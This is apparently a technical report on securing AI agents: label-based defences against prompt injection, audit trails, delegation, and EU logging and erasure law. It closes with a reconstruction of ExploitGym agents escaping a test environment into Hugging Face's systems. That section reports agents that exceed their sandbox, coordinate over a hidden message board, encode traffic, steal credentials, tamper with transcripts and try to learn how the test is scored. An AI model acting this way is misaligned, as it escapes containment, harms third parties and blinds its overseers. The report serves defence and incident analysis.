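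CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further in separating decisions from data. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside content. A quarantined model then reads emails and web pages, but it can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has its own policy about these records.

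Such policies can be more precise than a lattice. For example, a policy could require that the account number in a payment come from the company's supplier list. The guarantee then depends on someone writing the right policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that large organisations with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, which is not directly comparable with the FIDES figures because the models and policies differ.

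FIDES handles unexpected tool results more flexibly than CaMeL. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run, but an agent using FIDES can read a variable's contents and is then subject to the resulting restrictions.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, combines a fixed plan with a label lattice. A model writes the whole plan in a small language with six kinds of step, and a program checks the labels through every step before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, the task ends. SPA doesn't give the model the reason, because a model that could keep adjusting a rejected plan might eventually produce an unsafe version that passes.

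SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Suppose the agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The plan is what the user wanted, but the account number still has its untrusted label, so a policy that requires trusted payment details blocks the payment. With label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded on a version with several requests in a row.

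### Using a model to narrow the label

Another way to reduce over-tainting is to ignore the labels of any parts of the prompt that didn't influence the response. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a response, runs the model again with only those messages, and gives the new response the labels of those messages.

The second run is essential, because both copies of the Harbour Foods price can look irrelevant under leave-one-out scoring. If the harness runs the model again without either copy, the price almost certainly won't appear in the output. The choice of which messages to keep can still leak a little information, because it depended on the full prompt.

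RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, uses either a model or a model's internal attention weights to judge which data an output depends on. Shah and Kathrotia report that it prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo while completing only slightly fewer tasks. They also point out that attackers can aim planted instructions at any model that reads untrusted text, including one that assigns labels.

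*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. That would avoid blocking an email because of a source that barely influenced it. But the company would have to choose a threshold and accept any leaks below it.

### What the checks guarantee

If every source has the right label, the policy matches the company's intent, and every tool call goes through the check, FIDES guarantees that no tool call runs if its labels violate the policy, regardless of what an attacker has written or how the model responds.

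For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any fixed sequence of agent actions, the effects visible to outsiders must be the same whatever the secret data contains. This rules out copying a customer's price, or a number calculated from it, into a public document.

Checking data labels doesn't rule out leaks through the agent's choice of actions, known as *implicit flows*. Suppose the agent books a public meeting room whenever a client is behind on its payments. The booking contains no confidential data, but anyone who knows the pattern can learn about the client's finances from it. Tallam and Miller list similar leaks in CaMeL. For example, if a secret number determines how many times an agent fetches a page, the website's logs reveal that number. Errors and delays can also leak secret data when they depend on it.

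SPA tracks some of these flows. It gives every step inside an "if" branch or a loop the label of the data that the condition depends on, so the room booking would be labeled confidential and could not be added to the public calendar. SPA does not protect against leaks through delays. Costa and colleagues chose not to block implicit flows because a complete ban would effectively stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything secret.

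The guarantee also depends on correct labels. FIDES can take the readers of an email from its sender and recipient addresses. If somebody has forwarded the email, the label leaves out some people who also have it, but this error is safe because it only makes the check stricter than necessary. A more dangerous error occurs when a customer's typed note inherits the database's "trusted" label, because the check will then let the agent act on the note.

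A policy may allow more than the company intended. If a rule permits email to "partners" and the partner list still includes a firm whose contract ended last year, an email to that firm will pass the check. Label tracking won't reveal the problem, because the system is applying the rule as written.

An action can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious bank transaction. The transaction descriptions were in hidden variables, and the agent guessed from a large amount that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password. It had read nothing untrusted, so the policy allowed the change. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes the same limit in its own design, which blocks unauthorized actions but does not stop a user who is allowed to send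 email from sending a harmful one.

### The objection that strict labels make agents useless

The measured drops in task completion are large enough to take this objection seriously. When Girrens and Wang switched on label checks in SPA, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the version with several requests in a row. Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside data to an action requiring trusted input, as many ordinary tasks do.

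Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied whether a better arrangement of agents could solve the problem. They simulated teams of agents without a language model and counted the tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. With five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls counted by about 5 percentage points, or one call in 20, compared with direct communication. The coordinator picks up the labels of everything that passes through it and spreads them to the other agents.

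Direct links reduce this spread but give the company more connections to watch. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to one or two agents also helped. No arrangement removed the loss completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies will also need declassification.

The objection is strongest for tasks such as "do what this email asks", where the agent should follow the email if a colleague wrote it but not if an attacker did. An "untrusted" label alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the agent can't act unless a person endorses the email. Most of the failures in FIDES's banking tests were of this kind and were intended behavior.

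It is much weaker for tasks whose steps are clear from the request. An agent that only has to copy a price from a web page into an email can keep the page hidden throughout. The results for PRUDENTIA suggest that much of the early loss came from models opening variables they didn't need. Before deciding, a company should check how many of its own tasks have steps that are clear from the request, since a support desk that mostly answers standard questions will lose far less than one that carries out instructions from incoming mail.

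### Recomputing a decision from the log

Checking labels with ordinary code also makes the decisions easier to audit. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, a model proposes an action from a fixed list, and a function outside the model checks the action, its parameters and the context, then returns "allow" or "deny". The same inputs always give the same answer, so anyone who has the inputs and the function can repeat the decision.

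For this to work, the event record needs more than the verdict. If the harness had refused the email to the client, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Email tool; ana@client.example; hash of the text |
| Trust label of the context | Trusted |
| Permitted readers of the text | Support staff |
| Origin of that label | Join of the labels of customer rows 1–40 |
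| Policy | Version 12, with its hash |
| Other state | Version 88 of the staff list; no release on file |
| Decision | Refused, because the recipient isn't a permitted reader |

An auditor checks the hash of policy version 12, runs the policy on these inputs and compares the result with the recorded decision. Then the auditor follows the lineage back to the 40 rows and recomputes the join. If either result differs from the record, the harness had a fault, it used another version of the policy, or someone changed the record.

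The staff list matters because the same policy can produce a different result after someone joins or leaves. *Agent libOS* ties its releases to a particular version of its trusted-recipient list, so an auditor can likewise check them against a fixed list.

A model's judgement can't be repeated as reliably as a fixed rule. Shah and Kathrotia recommend having the model extract only structured facts, such as whether a text contains a price, and leaving the decision to fixed rules. The harness should log the model's prompt and answer. An auditor can then recompute everything except the model's answer, and can check that answer by reading the text.

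Recomputing a decision shows that the company applied its policy as written, but not that the data labels were correct. If somebody had wrongly labelled row 17 as readable by anyone, the auditor would get the same wrong permission that the harness did. The company can also test a stricter rule before it affects customers, by running last month's decisions through a draft of version 13 and counting how many emails the draft would have blocked.

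### Identity and delegation between organisations

So far one company has controlled all the labels and policies. Suppose the support agent now needs an outside accounting firm, Northgate, to check the tax on a client's invoice, and Northgate uses an agent for this work.

Northgate has to know whose agent is making the request. A key that identifies the agent is enough to verify its messages, but not to hold anyone responsible for them. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system that links each agent to a verified person or organisation. Two public agencies keep separate parts of the link, so identifying an agent's owner requires a legal order to each. Two companies with a contract can instead exchange lists of their agents' public keys, which is simpler.

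Identity doesn't show what the agent may ask for. For that, the support company can send a signed delegation with the request:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| From | Support agent 7, for the support company |
| To | Billing agent 3, for Northgate |
| Task | Check the tax on invoice 2291 |
| Permission | Read invoice 2291 |
| Label of the invoice | Trusted; support staff, client and Northgate's billing team |
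| Limits | One use, before 15:00 |
| Parent record | Hash of the record in the support company's log that led to the request |
| Signature | Made with support agent 7's key |

Permissions may only narrow as the task moves along. If P₀ is what the support agent may do, P₁ what it passes to Northgate and P₂ what Northgate passes to a subcontractor, each recipient checks that

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

The support agent is allowed to read and amend all invoices, but it gave Northgate's agent only the right to read invoice 2291. Northgate's agent can pass on no more than that right, and it must respect the same limit when using its own accounts. Northgate might have full access to the invoicing system for other work, but its agent would exceed the support company's request if it used that access to amend the invoice.

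Common software doesn't make these checks easy. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use, but none of which checked the values passed to those tools by default. They would therefore treat a request for invoice 2291 the same as one for invoice 2292.

The hash of the parent record connects the two companies' logs without revealing the support company's data, and it would expose any later change to that record. An auditor with access to both logs can follow the task from one to the other.

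### Approvals that work only once

Approvals need special care when a task crosses a trust boundary. Suppose an employee approves one refund of €50, and the support agent asks a payment company's agent to make it. The reply gets lost, so the support agent tries again, and the harness issues a new one-time token. The payment company receives two valid tokens, each used once, and pays €100.

Shah and Kathrotia report that this can also happen when agents replan or delegate. Single-use tokens don't prevent it, because the system can issue several tokens for the same approval. The issuer therefore has to keep a use count, as described earlier, for each approval rather than each token.

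In the refund case, every token should carry the approval's number, and the payment company should ask the support company whether that approval is still unused before it pays. The support company answers and marks the approval as used in a single step, so two requests can't both be told it is unused. If the payment company then crashes before paying, the approval is marked as used but the refund hasn't been paid. A person can fix this by comparing the two companies' records, which is usually less trouble than recovering a second refund.

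### Whether to accept another organisation's labels

Northgate's agent replies that the tax is correct and labels the answer "trusted; readable by Northgate's billing team and the support company's support staff". The signature proves that Northgate attached this label, but not that the support company should believe it.

Believing the label's restriction on readers is fairly safe, because a false restriction can only keep data from people who might otherwise have seen it. Believing "trusted" is risky, because if an attacker controls Northgate's agent, that label would let the attacker's text trigger payments at the support company.

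SPA offers a useful model here. Girrens and Wang give every tool a minimum label for its results, which the system joins with the labels of the inputs. A company can treat a partner like a tool and set

label(received) = translated label ⊔ minimum label for that partner

Suppose the support company's minimum for Northgate is "untrusted; support staff and finance staff". The received answer then becomes untrusted, and only the support staff may read it, since Northgate's label didn't include the finance staff. If the companies have worked together for years, the support company might endorse only Northgate's answers about tax.

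*SafeFlow* (2026), a design for teams of agents, follows the same cautious principle. When two sources disagree about a label, it combines both labels.

To translate labels, the two companies need an agreed table that maps each name to actual people or roles, because Northgate's "billing team" has no meaning in the support company's systems and both companies may use "confidential" for different things. The table needs a version number so that an auditor can recompute the result. A name that isn't in the table should add no readers. If the system ignored a restriction because it didn't recognize the name, a spelling mistake could make a private document public.

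Accepting restrictions also carries a risk, because a careless or hostile partner could label everything "readable by nobody" and leave the support agent unable to send anything to anyone. If incoming data stays in a variable until the agent needs it, the label applies only to that data.

When the support company sends the invoice, Northgate may promise to respect the reader list, but *Agent libOS* explicitly provides no control over a recipient after delivery, and the other label systems cannot control Northgate's computers either. The support company should therefore send only what it would send if Northgate ignored the label, which in this case might be the invoice total and tax rate without the client's name.

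## Keeping, disclosing and erasing records

The trail of the support run contains a customer's question, forty rows of customer data, an employee's approval and the full text of the email. If the company deletes the trail after a week, it can't answer a complaint that arrives in the second week. If the company never deletes anything, the trail grows into a second copy of the customer database, and some of the people in it may have a legal right to have their data erased.

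### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on providers, which develop a high-risk system and market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person should get a loan. An agent that answers business customers' questions about their plans probably isn't high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
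|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the logs under its own control |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

Article 12 specifies the purposes of the logs but, for most systems, not their fields. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after its release. Only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data have a minimum list of fields. They must log when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

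Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or outside anchors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that it prescribes no cryptography. A text file that any administrator can edit could therefore satisfy its wording, though it would be poor evidence in a dispute.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't meet the article's requirements when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. These logs record inputs, outputs and tool calls, but many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is one reading of the law, and Article 12 doesn't explicitly require records of approvals outside biometric identification. But a company that doesn't keep them won't be able to tell whether many of its own rules were followed.

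The words "under its control" matter when a supplier runs the agent, because the company may have nothing to keep if the supplier has the only copy of the log. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often outlasts the contract with its supplier, so a company should regularly export its logs.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030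 even without such changes.

### Draft standards and US rules

Two standards should fill in some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, the international one, covers AI system logging in general. Its draft lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, suspected attacks and users' requests, according to the *Artificial intelligence* page of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The draft also has separate clauses on access to logs for third parties, users and providers. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), but neither it nor its European companion was finished.

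The companion standard, prEN 18229-1, ties logging to the AI Act. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, national standards bodies began reviewing the draft in May 2026, and CEN expects to publish it on 30 May 2027. That is only about six months before the first duties apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must then review each standard. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

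Under the European draft, how long a company must keep logs depends on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep them until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For example, if an agent wrongly rejects a loan application and the applicant learns the reason two years later, a log that the company deleted after six months could not be used to trace the error.

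The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than what engineers usually mean when they build a hash chain. A company claiming integrity in this sense would also need a way to find missing events, such as comparing its log with the mail provider's receipts.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12 of the AI Act. The NSA guidance on signed ledgers is more specific than Article 12, but it is only advice. Some rules for particular industries are binding. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite, or in a system that logs every change and deletion with its time and author. A broker whose agent writes to clients may therefore need stronger protection for some records than Article 12 requires.

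### How much storage a trail needs

Event records are small. Shah and Kathrotia calculate that at 512 bytes per record, a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. Six months of these records take up 94 terabytes. A company with 1,000 runs a day would need 94 gigabytes for the same period, which fits on a laptop.

The content the records refer to takes more space than the records themselves, and the amount depends on how the harness stores it. Every model call resends the whole prompt. Suppose a run has 100 model calls and each adds 8 kilobytes of new text. If the harness saves the full prompt each time, it stores 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 40,400 kilobytes, or about 40 megabytes. If it saves each piece of text once and lists the pieces in each prompt by their hashes, it needs only 0.8 megabytes for the text.

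The table compares these options for a million runs a day, with an assumed 300 megabytes of screenshots per run:

| What the company keeps | Per run | Per day | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event records | 0.5 MB | 0.5 TB | 94 TB |
| Text, with each piece saved once | 0.8 MB | 0.8 TB | 146 TB |
| Text, with the full prompt saved at every call | 40 MB | 40 TB | 7,400 TB |
| Screenshots | 300 MB | 300 TB | 55,000 TB |

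Screenshots are hard to avoid for an agent that operates a web browser or desktop. A harness can often run a command again to get its output, but it can't return to a screen that has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only the relevant part of the screen or the differences between successive images, and removing visible personal data before archiving. These steps save space and protect privacy.

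### Why a hash can't replace the content

A company that keeps only hashes, hoping to save space and avoid privacy problems, can confirm a text only if someone else still has a copy.

If the company loses the text of the support email, an auditor can't find out from its hash whether it contained the Harbour Foods price. An email of 8,000 bytes has 64,000 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length but only 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes. A huge number of files therefore share each hash, and nothing in the hash indicates which of them was the email.

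The customer can still supply a copy of the email, and the auditor can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. The auditor can't check the prompt this way, because only the company ever held it.

### Guessing the data behind a hash

The counting argument assumes that the text could be almost anything. If there are few enough plausible values to try them all, someone can hash each one and look for a match. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can compute about ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second. If a log replaces each customer's phone number with its hash, someone with such a card can therefore recover a number in about one second.

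Prices are even easier to guess. If a competitor knows that a record contains only the sentence "Harbour Foods pays €… a year", it can find any whole-euro price up to €100,000 in at most 100,000 attempts.

A *keyed hash* prevents this by mixing in a secret key:

tag = HMAC(key, phone number)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function. Without the key, an outsider can't test guesses at a phone number by computing their HMACs. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that reviewers will have to read.

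Anyone with the key, including the company's own staff, can still test guesses. The same phone number also gives the same tag each time, so a reader can tell that one customer contacted the company twelve times, even without knowing who it was. Changing the key every month would limit this, but would also make it harder for an auditor to follow a customer's case from one month to the next.

Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor discussed these risks in a 2019 joint paper on hashing. In their view, hashing is generally a form of pseudonymisation, so the result is still personal data. A company that considers its hashes anonymous has to support this with an analysis of how easily someone could identify the people behind them.

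### Opening three events out of a thousand

An auditor investigating the support email needs to read perhaps three events: the database query, the approval and the sent email. The same log may hold 997 others about customers unrelated to the complaint. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so the company can decrypt some events without decrypting the rest.

The recorder doesn't store all those keys. It computes them from one master secret with HKDF, a function that turns one key into many others and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. For epoch t and event i,

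Kₜ = HKDF(master, epoch number t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event number i)

Suppose the 1,000 events fill ten epochs of 100, and the three relevant events are in epoch 4. The audit then works as follows:

1. The company gives the auditor the three event keys, the encrypted contents, the event records and their Merkle proofs.
2. The auditor decrypts each event's content and hashes it.
3. The auditor compares the result with the hash in the event record, which shows that the company hasn't substituted another text.
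4. The auditor uses the proof to check that the record belongs to the epoch root the company published at the time.

The auditor can't work back from the three event keys to K₄, so the other 97 events in the epoch stay closed.

Handing over K₄ itself would save the company a little work, but it would let the auditor decrypt the entire epoch. The event numbers are in the unencrypted records, so the auditor could put each one into the formula and compute all 100 keys. The master secret would let the auditor decrypt all 1,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme protects the other events only if the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the company to surrender an epoch key, the court can decrypt every event in that epoch.

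A company could instead create a random key for each event and store the keys in a separate table. At 32 bytes per key, a billion events a day would add 32 gigabytes daily, about 6% of the space for the event records. No single key would then decrypt all the records in an epoch, although a court could still demand the entire table.

In the meantime, encryption leaves the tool's name and the time readable in the event records. This helps an auditor notice a fourth event that the company failed to mention, but it also lets anyone with the records see when an employee approved an email, or that the agent used a tool for sick-leave requests.

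### Erasing data from a permanent log

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it. A company may keep data that another law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. It could therefore refuse to erase the disputed email while the complaint is open.

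Erasing records once those reasons no longer apply can be difficult. Deleting a record from the middle of a hash chain breaks the chain, and nobody can delete data from a public blockchain. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. It also warned that personal data generally remains personal data after encryption or hashing, and advised against storing it on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles.

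The Agent Flight Recorder avoids most of the conflict by keeping content outside the chain. The company can delete the encrypted content of an event, and all the hashes and proofs will still match. It should also add a record of when and why the content was deleted and who authorized it. Without that record, an auditor can't tell whether the company complied with a customer's request or destroyed evidence.

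Deleting every copy of a record is difficult when backups exist in several places, so companies often destroy the encryption key instead, which makes all the copies unreadable. If each event's key is computed from an epoch key, deleting only the event's key leaves the record readable, because a company that still has the epoch key can compute the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore call for destroying the epoch key or encrypting it again under other keys. Their formula implies that the master secret must also be destroyed, since anyone who has it can recompute the epoch key.

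Destroying an epoch key also makes the other 99 events unreadable, unless the company first re-encrypts them under new keys. Random keys avoid this problem because the company can delete one without affecting the others. But a single event can contain data about many people. If all 40 customer rows share a key, deleting it to erase one customer's data would also destroy the evidence about the other 39. A company that expects erasure requests should encrypt each customer's data with a separate key.

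The hash in the event record also remains after the key is gone. In the Flight Recorder's design, the hash covers the readable text, so someone could still test guesses against it. Guessing a long email is hopeless, but guessing might work for an event that contains little more than a phone number. To prevent this, the recorder could add a random value to each text before hashing it, keep that value with the encrypted content, and destroy both together.

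Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy, and whether the remaining records can still be linked to a person. For example, a list of times and tools may be enough to identify an employee who works the night shift alone.

The same customer's details may also be outside the audit trail, in the agent's memory, in a summary, and in an email to another company. The company erasing the data can use the lineage graph to find copies that a search for the customer's name would miss, but it has to do this before it erases the graph's links.

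### Who may read the trail

A full audit trail records the people who use the agent as well as the agent. It shows what each employee asked for, when they asked, and how long they took to approve an email. If an employee approves a two-page message after four seconds, an auditor has good reason to ask whether anyone read it. A manager could use the same entries to rank employees by speed, which isn't why the company collected them. Before it starts recording, the company should decide which uses it permits and tell its employees.

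The trail also gathers data that the company normally keeps apart. The customer database, the calendar and the mail system each have their own access rules, but an agent may read from all three in one run and leave copies in one store. If every developer can open the debugging logs, they can all read the forty customer rows. The stored content should keep the labels the harness gave it, so only people who could read the original can read the copy.

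The trail is complete, in order and easy to search, which makes it useful to thieves as well as auditors. Tool call arguments may also include passwords or access tokens that a thief could use to enter other systems. The harness should remove these secrets before it writes the record, because deleting them later is as hard as deleting personal data. Giving the encrypted content and the keys to different teams also helps, because a thief who breaks into one store gets nothing readable.

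The company should record each release of a key, including who requested it, why, and which events they opened. It can then check whether its auditors looked only at the events they were investigating. The rule should also cover AI models that search the trail. Instructions planted in a web page remain dangerous after the page is archived, and a model that reads them during an audit might follow them.

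Under the amended AI Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation created or maintained under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the provider or deployer. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies under its supervision that don't answer a formal demand for information. A company that has given the only copy of its keys to one employee could be unable to answer such a demand if that employee leaves, so at least two people should be able to recover the keys together.

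## Reconstructing an incident from the records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed the incident from different records.

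### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters, according to the company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three actions a minute for four and a half days.

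Most of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a code-testing sandbox run by a customer of a cloud company and worked from there. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. The staff matched the entries to individual commands and then looked for traces of the same actions in their own platform logs.

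The sandbox and platform logs complement each other. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the sandbox logs alone would have exaggerated the damage. With only the platform logs, it would have been hard to tell that thousands of scattered events belonged to one campaign. The total counts only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and without the sandbox logs the reconstruction would have been much poorer.

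Other records helped show what the agents had not done. Network logs ruled out bulk copying of an internal database, and the published software packages still matched their expected hashes, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's longer report by the IT company noze. Both checks assume that the agents hadn't altered the logs or the expected hashes.

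A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because the agents had encoded their traffic. The analysts found the rest once they could decode it. A company that had kept only extracts of the readable text would have lost that evidence permanently.

### An alert in June and a match in July

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, shows that the company had warning signs two weeks before the intrusion.

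| Date | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network led to an ExploitGym run that was using a software package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server had failed, and someone or something had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
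| 7 July | No new finding | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their cases |

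Staff traced the first alert to the right evaluation and noticed the message board, but let the run continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the board or understand its significance. More detailed logs might not have changed the outcome, because nobody had a clear rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

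The match on 20 July depended on details that both companies happened to have. OpenAI found the credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server. The match came seven days after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the first alert.

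Without a shared identifier, the companies might have kept investigating two separate incidents. An agent that breaks into a system doesn't attach the parent-record hash that lets cooperating companies link their logs.

Attribution was similarly weak inside OpenAI, where many research workloads shared a credential for the package server. A login with that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

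OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI makes this claim knowing what to look for. The June alert reached people in time too, and they didn't stop the run.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what outsiders could establish. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August.

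They worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators had a much less complete picture on their first two visits, when they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them suggested that these transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it used a simpler search that looked for mentions of the main message board in ExploitGym transcripts from the period.

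To test the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had written each one, much like comparing the support agent's log with the mail provider's receipts. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages that can be traced to an exact action could be from about 86% to 97%.

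The check covers only messages on that board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through the package server, but some agents also exchanged files elsewhere, through the kind of unlogged channel described earlier. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, partly because the agents' containers had been reset.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reported that none of the attempts to do this that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had given hashes of the transcripts to an outside party in July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone changed the files afterwards.

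Wijk and colleagues also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, only ask for data, and they couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

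The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Roughly 30% of the agents they classified were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The two motives were often hard to separate, and written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, but Hugging Face did not have this evidence.

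### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date.

Between two such moments, they spread the entries evenly. If an agent saw the time t₁ and later t₂, with n steps from one to the other, the estimated time of step k is

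t = t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose the agent saw 10:00:00 and then, 20 steps later, 10:10:00. Assuming evenly spaced steps, the estimate for the fifth step is 10:02:30. If the agent spent nine of those ten minutes waiting for one command, the estimate could be wrong by several minutes.

Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The known times tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real task. Errors could be far larger where known times were sparse, and the worst was about nine hours.

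These estimates are precise enough to show that activity peaked on 11 July, but not to show which of two agents acted first if their actions were ten seconds apart. That order matters when one agent may have copied the other. A harness can avoid the problem by writing the time into each record, which adds only a few bytes.

### Language models as log readers

Both investigations relied on language models because the logs were too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues describe transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens. Even a transcript of two million tokens has roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so 1,300 of them would take about 130,000 hours.

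Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with helping to detect the intrusion by correlating the signals that exposed it. In noze's account of the later timeline, however, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody rated them as serious enough or combined them in time.

After the attack, Hugging Face used models to read more than 17,000 recorded events, build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A company that expects to investigate its own agents should choose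 and test a model it can run itself in advance.

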